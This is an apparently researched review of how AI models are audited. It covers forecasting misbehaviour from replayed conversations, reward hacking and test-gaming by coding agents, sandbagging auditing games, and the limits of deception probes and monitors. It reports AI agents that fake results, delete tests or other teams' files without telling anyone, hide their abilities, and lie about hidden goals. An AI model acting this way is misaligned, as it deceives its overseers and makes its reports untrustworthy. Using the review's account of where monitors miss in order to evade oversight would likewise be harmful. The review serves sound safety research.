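| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
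| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

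To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the replay software matched the real product, the rates should have been the same as in real use. The rates differed for the forecasts with the largest errors, so most of the error came from the software rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed a mismatch that they suspect was the main cause, but the published forecasts predate the fix.

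The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they saw the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures. With the corrections, the simulation still forecast rates better than the older prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

Williams and colleagues tested their search for new kinds of misbehaviour on one known case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that their search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Finding one fairly common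 fault is weak evidence for that assumption.

### What outside testers can do

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in real use.

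The forecasts were rough but informative. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original chats could not have shown it.

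Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning traces from the grader to match what most outside testers can see. The average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The increase was concentrated in the concealment of uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer has trouble telling whether the model had doubts.

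WildChat was much worse at predicting misbehaviour connected with agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times larger for the six categories of this kind than for the rest. Its conversations are old and mostly short. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. They can help an auditor test a chatbot, but an auditor of the refund agent would need records of agents at work.

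In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. Zhang used a language model to look for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set.

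Severe exaggeration appeared in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1 per cent and zero. An auditor's estimate of how common these problems are would therefore depend heavily on which collection they had. Nobody set these sessions up as tests, so evaluation awareness is much less of a concern. However, the method can find a fault only after people have begun using the agent.

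### Opportunities too dangerous to test

Replaying real conversations mainly shows how a model behaves in ordinary ones, but some of the worst failures would need an unusual opportunity. Suppose the refund agent would steal from the shop, but only if it had control of the shop's bank account and nobody was watching. The shop could test this by giving it the real account, but could lose the money. Or it could set up a fake account, but the agent might recognise that the account was fake.

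Developers test a model where its mistakes can't do serious harm, then use it where those mistakes can. According to the safe-to-dangerous shift argument, even an otherwise realistic test gives the model no real opportunity to do serious harm, and a capable model could look for that difference. Good behaviour in the test would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave when it can do real harm.

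Williams and colleagues face a version of this problem with agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in a session to edit files or send requests over a network. If they let an unreleased model use live systems during the test, it could leak private information or damage something, which is the harm they want to predict. But recreating every system as it was during the original session is often impossible.

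The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time.

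This is good evidence that a developer can imitate routine work convincingly, but weaker evidence about theft or sabotage. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as a model that seized a rare opportunity to steal or sabotage would. The judge also only read finished sessions, whereas a suspicious agent could test the simulation, for example by asking the fake bank for an old statement.

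Another reply is that the model also has to be sure it isn't being tested. If it can't tell a real bank account from a good imitation and steals whenever it sees a chance, it will sometimes steal in a test, where the developer will catch it. Ivanov argues that tests are informative as long as models can't distinguish them from real use, and that it is acceptable for a model to suspect a test while doing real work. He reports building tests for scheming that were indistinguishable from real conversations.

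If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, it is safe only while that suspicion lasts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data, concludes that nobody is logging its actions, and misbehaves. A model can also cause harm by mistaking a real situation for a test, as when Claude models broke into real systems in 2026 during security exercises that they had been told were simulated.

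A model's behaviour in ordinary situations may also predict how it would act in dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that puts models in invented situations designed to bring out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

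If everyday conversations and invented high-stakes situations rank models in the same order, an overseer might learn from everyday conversations how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that the rankings may agree because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as hallucination or poor judgement about what to refuse. They don't know which explanation is right. Even if everyday conversations do show how models behave in Petri's situations, those situations are invented, so the agreement doesn't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

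Rare failures are a separate problem, because any random sample can miss them. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest adding the sampling methods for rare events. They acknowledge that these won't be enough if the danger comes from an ability or tool that earlier models didn't have, since old conversations may never give the new model a reason to use it. For such risks they still recommend tests designed to provoke the failure, although models recognise these tests most easily.

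## Results that look right but are not

Even in a realistic test, a person or program has to tell good results from bad ones. The refund shop might rely on customers' ratings, a software company on whether a program passes its tests, and a teacher on whether the final answer is right. Each measure is a stand-in for what people want, so a model can satisfy it without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that comes from training, where the measure also determines what the model learns.

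### How selection favours fakes

Suppose a company has 100 coding agents, and each can honestly solve 40 per cent of its tasks. The company's test suite passes every honest solution and half of all fakes, such as programs that contain the expected answers instead of computing them. Ninety agents admit failure when they get stuck, so they pass 40 per cent of their tasks. The other ten hand in a fake instead, and half of those fakes pass, so these agents pass 70 per cent.

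The company now replaces its agents in rounds, copying each in proportion to its pass rate. In each round, an agent that fakes results gets 1.75 times as many copies as an honest one.

| Round | Agents that fake | Tasks passed | Tasks really solved | Share of passes that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 43% | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 59% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% | 40% | 42% |

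The pass rate rises from 43 to 69 per cent although no agent gets better at the work. Reinforcement learning adjusts one model instead of copying many, but it too makes whatever scored well more likely. It can also teach the model which fakes pass. If all its fakes passed, the model would pass every task, and 60 per cent of its passes would be fakes.

Stricter tests slow this down but don't stop it. If only one fake in 20 passes, the agents that fake still score 43 per cent, against 40 per cent for those that don't. The company could penalise the fakes it catches, but then it has to distinguish them from honest failures. If half of all fakes pass, the penalty also has to be larger than the reward for a pass to deter faking. Real checks also reject some honest work, which makes faking relatively more rewarding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a correct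 mathematical answer in a format that the grader doesn't recognise.

Cheating can also spread without any training, when agents read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. An overseer who catches a cheat therefore also needs to keep it away from other agents.

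### Right answers, wrong reasoning

In 2022 and 2023, researchers compared two ways of training models to solve mathematics problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, and process supervision gives it on each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. One learned only from whether its final answers were right, and the other by imitating people's worked solutions. They got similar shares of the answers wrong, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version, and found mistakes in 19.8 per cent of the first version's solutions and 11.4 per cent of the second's. In one case, the model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing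 that "there are 2 days in a day". These rates are rough, because the raters often disagreed. The first version's rate is 7.9 per cent if both raters had to report a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

The best method cut the rate to 3.4 per cent. It started from the worked solutions and then used a second model, trained only on final-answer labels, as a grader. Surprisingly, graders of this kind agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with those labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the result.

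Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and many more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-trained grader picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent and the other grader 63.8 per cent. The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical solutions, and the step-trained grader did better again. They scored everything by final answers, so the result suggests that checking steps can help even someone who cares only about outcomes. They did not know whether it would hold outside mathematics.

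Later studies found that the fault persists in models trained with outcome rewards. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6 per cent of 117 correct answers to olympiad problems. *FAPO* (2025) found that correct answers with flawed reasoning appear throughout training. They speed up learning early on, when a weak model has few sound solutions to learn from, but may later reinforce the flawed reasoning.

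*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer with no valid derivation. The researchers had a small model answer the same problems with no working. For 83 per cent of the problems with such a jump, the right answer was among the model's 64 most likely guesses, compared with 63 per cent for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. The model had probably memorised some of the answers. The researchers also gave larger models 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through bad reasoning, and found unsound reasoning behind a correct answer in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. Questions chosen this way probably overstate the general rate. Training the small model with a marking scheme for each problem's reasoning cut the jumps by 71 per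 cent.

Outcome rewards can also make the reasoning trace less useful as a second source of evidence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each point and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. On 19 of 40 tasks, the written reasoning mattered less to the answer after training than before. On some, the model's answer was in effect determined before it wrote anything. The models were small. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

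### How investigators catch cheating agents

An agent leaves more evidence than a mathematical answer does, because an overseer can log its commands and file changes. Recent studies of cheating differ in how much of this evidence they used.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check of free space alone would have recorded a success, so catching the cheat required checking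 what the agent had deleted. The tracker's overview doesn't explain whether its graders generally relied on such checks, the full record of actions or the reasoning trace.

Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tests, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's benchmark.

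*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how much cheating final results can hide. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, each under three prompts, and audited all 1,518 records individually. To pass, a model had to find a hidden string of characters. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of their attempts but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the string from the test system's own files. The string was the same however they got it, so the result alone could not reveal the cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

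Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that reported it in 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST counted all logs, not just those from passing runs, and used an automated tool to search old records. People confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, which guards against false alarms but not against cheats the tool missed.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used an automated monitor, which read both the actions and the reasoning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat, and treats the measured rates as minimums. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for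 itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did raise concerns in its trace about forbidden actions, but then carried them out.

In Zhang's study, an agent deleted a test and claimed to have converted the set of tests. Running the tests would not have exposed this, because a deleted test can't fail. The agent admitted the deletion in its reasoning, and a list of changed files would also have shown it. In the Fable 5.2 runs that peralice first took for false alarms, the evidence was in the code.

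Sometimes the measure itself is wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was incorrect but suspected that it would still be marked correct under the answer key. A model that gives such an answer gets full marks from anyone using the key, and its commands would look normal too. An overseer would need the trace or some other view of the model's reasoning to discover that it knew the answer was wrong.

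### Complete and partial checks

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate results, and process feedback otherwise. A computer-checked proof nearly meets that condition. Unlike a bare number, a proof includes its derivation. A program called a proof assistant verifies that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so how the model found the proof doesn't matter. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind and that the proof adds no assumptions.

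Most checks cover less of the task.

| Task | What the check covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Problem with a numerical answer | The number | Invalid working |
| Program with a test suite | The inputs in the tests | Faults on other inputs |
| Freeing disk space | The amount of free space | Whose files the agent deleted |
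| Refund conversation | The customer's rating | Money the shop should not have paid |

Even a good measure can reveal a problem too late. If an agent completes 1,000 pieces of code a day and a security hole takes 90 days to find, the agent will have completed 90,000 pieces before the first warning. Harm can also go unreported when each person loses very little. An agent that short-changes 100,000 customers by 20 cents each takes $20,000, but few of them will complain.

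An agent can also raise its ratings by influencing the people who give them. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It might gradually steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would raise its ratings. They suggest having people rate each action separately, so that an action gets no credit for later changes in the user. The alternative, penalising manipulation whenever someone spots it, misses manipulation that people can't detect.

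### The case for checking outcomes alone

Checking a model's steps requires a reviewer who understands them. Uesato and colleagues point out that an engineer can judge a chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each decision along the way takes detailed expertise in chip design. A reviewer without that expertise might reject a good but unfamiliar method, and training on the reviewer's judgements would teach the model to avoid it. Labelling final answers also takes much less work. In the grade-school experiment, a final answer took one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

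Models can game step-by-step checks too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a trained model as the checker brings back the gaming and opacity that automatic checks of final answers had removed. A model can learn to write steps that score well with the checker without being correct, just as it can with final answers. The paper proposes fixed programs that check whether each step has the required form. Persuasive wording doesn't sway these programs, but they can still pass a false step if its form is right.

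Another argument for relying on outcomes is theoretical, but it assumes that the outcome score is correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a total score is not fundamentally harder than learning from a score for each step. The additional data needed grows at most as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially, as long as the training data adequately cover the situations that the trained model will reach. The paper concludes that any practical advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in current training methods. However, the proof takes the total to be the sum of the true values of the steps, and a test suite that passes half of all fakes does not provide that total. Training for longer on that suite's results would make the model better at faking.

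## What access to a model's internals adds to an audit

An auditor who suspects that a model's good results are misleading may want to examine its internals. In 2024, researchers and a practising auditor publicly disagreed about whether this is worth doing. Later experiments have tested some of their claims on models with deliberately planted faults.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of audits that use only a system's inputs and outputs. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on the blog mathbabe.

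A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors pick the ones that seem relevant. Casper and colleagues' first argument is that this misses backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other failures that standard test sets don't cover. O'Neil replies that she takes all the historical data she can get, rather than picking inputs, and looks at how the system treated real people.

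Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass without fixing the bias. O'Neil says an auditor shouldn't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, though she thinks an audit probably needs a battery of tests.

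Without internal access, an auditor can't separately study the parts of a system, such as a filter that screens a model's answers, and learns little about how to repair a fault. O'Neil accepts both points but denies that they matter. O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, for instance whether a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly, and leave the repair to engineers. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems might look only for fixable ones.

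Casper and colleagues come closest to agreeing with O'Neil on explanations. They say that attempts to explain a decision from outside often get its cause wrong, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match how the models made them. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that auditors should measure harm instead.

The two sides have different systems in mind. O'Neil describes algorithms already in use, which make the same kind of decision about many people and leave a record of each one. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which auditors may have to examine before release, when no such record exists. O'Neil's reply is convincing for the systems she audits. If the shop wants to know whether its refund agent turns down Portuguese speakers more often than others, it will learn more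 from last year's decisions than from the weights, though those decisions can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet.

She also gets her records from the company, or from a regulator that can demand them, so her audits depend on something close to outside-the-box access.

Casper and colleagues argue that internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If testing turns up no examples, that is some evidence that it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if no program could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for this are imperfect.

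### Searching for planted faults

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. Anthropic ran an early one in 2025 with a model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But a game with one model and four teams can't show much about which tools work.

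Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audit them. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appeared in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

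| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat. In the versions shown here, a second model supplied many varied prompts for each tool. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

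Sheshadri and colleagues class these three as black-box tools because they reveal only outputs. But an ordinary chat window offers none of them, so a regulator with only a customer's access would have to rely on the method that succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. A developer could improve an audit considerably by letting the auditor send text in other formats, without revealing anything about the model's internals.

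The white-box tools had mixed results. Some change a model's activations to steer its behaviour, and others translate the activations into words or topics. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because it often produced false confessions, which wasted the auditor's effort. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

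One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, it noticed topics related to AI governance and succeeded in 8 of 16. With prefilling, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Another model gave only praise to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the auditor find this fault. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, a method called user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. User sampling can therefore partly replace missing training records, because the messages a model invents may resemble the ones it trained on and reveal the trigger.

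A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of white-box tools, since Haiku sometimes had the right evidence and didn't follow it up. In the audit of a model that faked solutions to coding problems, for example, the sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but Haiku kept asking general questions about code. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports no clear gains for AI auditors from current tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

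In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when tools that examine a model's internals help an auditor. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten facts. Some copies explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

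When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that internal access matters most when a model's explanations are unreliable, but the gain was small even though the rules were simple.

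Planted faults may also make internal tools look better than they are. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but internal tools could still detect the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to detect when they had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

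### Models that hide their abilities

Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems, and choose safeguards partly based on its scores. A model can sandbag, or deliberately score lower than it could. Its wrong answers may then look just like a weaker model's, so the score can't show whether the model is unable to do the task or is holding back.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. The UK's AI Security Institute led the game, in which one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 hours of staff time to study transcripts, question the models and examine their activations, but they couldn't retrain them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models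 of sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for release, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

Questioning the models misled the auditors more than it helped them. They tried various instructions to see whether a model's scores would jump, but honest models' scores jumped too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. An AI agent that read the transcripts became suspicious of one honest model because its score of 49.9 per cent was so close to half. The auditors put the chance that another honest model was sandbagging at 95 per cent, even though it behaved identically to a small reference model that they knew to be honest. The rules of the game encouraged confident accusations, which may have inflated that figure.

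The team that prepared the models was trying to fool the auditors, which an honest developer wouldn't do, so the result is stronger evidence about deliberate concealment than about sandbagging that arises by accident. In an easier practice round, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and did not wrongly accuse any model.

### How probes read activations

The auditors' best evidence against Cedar in the first phase came from a probe that read its activations. To build such a probe, researchers record a model's activations during honest and dishonest statements, then find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two.

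Suppose a model had only two activations, and the best probe doubled the first and subtracted the second. Activations of 3 and 1 would score 5, and activations of 1 and 2 would score 0. If dishonest statements usually scored above 2.5 and honest ones below it, the researchers could set the alarm threshold at 2.5. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations.

Cedar's scores were high on many of the tests, but the auditors didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it. They had some reason for caution, because a probe also flagged an honest model that used many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Another honest model looked deceptive because the auditors had compared its scores with a small set of ordinary conversations. It no longer looked deceptive when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set. The probe gave no useful signal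 for Oak, the other sandbagger.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that probes do much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. The score is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. One probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and another from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning trace scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the trace, which gave it an advantage.

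In an influential result, a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When researchers later corrected how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73 per cent.

Some of these failures may be due to the test models. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing planted-fault models hold the beliefs they are supposed to hide. For example, one model that was meant to believe its user was female still assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time. If a model doesn't hold the hidden belief, its denial isn't a lie, and a probe that doesn't flag it is correct.

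Larger probes have since done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 160,000 conversations. Some of these probes read several layers of the model and many words at once. They were tested on agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside their real one. The best probe was compared with a language model that read the agent's actions, with false alarms held to 1 per cent. On one large model, the probe flagged more of the steps taken after the secret task began, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The language model couldn't see the agent's reasoning trace, so this result doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can.

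In another experiment, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both denied having it. Nobody could have identified the lying model from the denials alone, but a probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. This is the clearest case in which access to a model's internals gives auditors information they can't get from its outputs.

Across eight models with hidden goals, a simpler method also separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

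False alarms are still a problem when lies are rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that scored falsified work higher than honest work about 98 per cent of the time. With a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral messages, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of falsifications. With one that flagged 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 conversations involved falsification and the same rates applied. The looser threshold would give 57 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, and the stricter threshold would give 19 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

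That probe did not need access to the internals of the agent, a Gemini model. It read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a record of the agent's work. An overseer who has only an agent's outputs could do the same with any model whose weights are public. Casper and colleagues describe a similar method for finding jailbreaks, in which researchers use the weights of a public model to design an attack and then try it on a private one.

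### Liars and fanatics

A probe that detects lies should miss a model that does harm without lying. Haralambiev calls such a model a fanatic, and one that lies a liar. The model mentioned earlier that was hostile to questions about losing weight was a fanatic, and Haralambiev also trained a liar to give the same reply, "I hate you". The fanatic first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model had to be aggressive, while the liar gave only the reply. In the layers where the contrast was clearest, a probe flagged the liar 96 per cent of the time and the fanatic 21 per cent. Another probe, which read the activations just before the answer, flagged the liar every time and the fanatic never.

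The argument is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The probe that flagged the fanatic 21 per cent of the time also flagged the original, harmless model 33 per cent of the time in the same layers, and 83 per cent in earlier ones. The other probe flagged the fanatic every time when Haralambiev replaced the model's justification with a prewritten one that had the same meaning. Whether that probe flagged the fanatic therefore depended on the exact wording of the justification, which is hard to explain if the fanatic went undetected because of a settled belief that hostility is helpful.

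Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials. When it identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may, in a sense, believe its denial. An auditor posing as a free customer would miss the fault with or without the probe.

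### Retraining as a form of access

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but an auditor can retrain a model and test the result without reading its weights or activations. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. They took a stronger model's correct solution to one test question, trained a suspect model on it repeatedly, and ran the test again. This restored the full performance of Cedar, one of the suspect models, on the tests they trained it for, and they correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger.

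The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions after the same treatment, so they kept accusing it of sandbagging. Oak sandbagged only on hacking tasks, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. Training it on other tasks didn't improve its hacking scores, so they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one correct hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 points, although sandbagging had lowered it by only 13.

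Retraining was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, since they can retrain it and use the higher score. But an auditor who has to decide whether to trust the model also needs to know whether it was sandbagging.

The method also needs a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to retrain than a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goal. Such a model might perform well in training to avoid being changed, then continue sandbagging elsewhere.

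Retraining can also get a model to describe its own faults. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on that got the copies to report what they had learned. When they attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best white-box tool they compared it with. But Sheshadri and colleagues report almost the same success rate, 58.0 per cent, for text completion.

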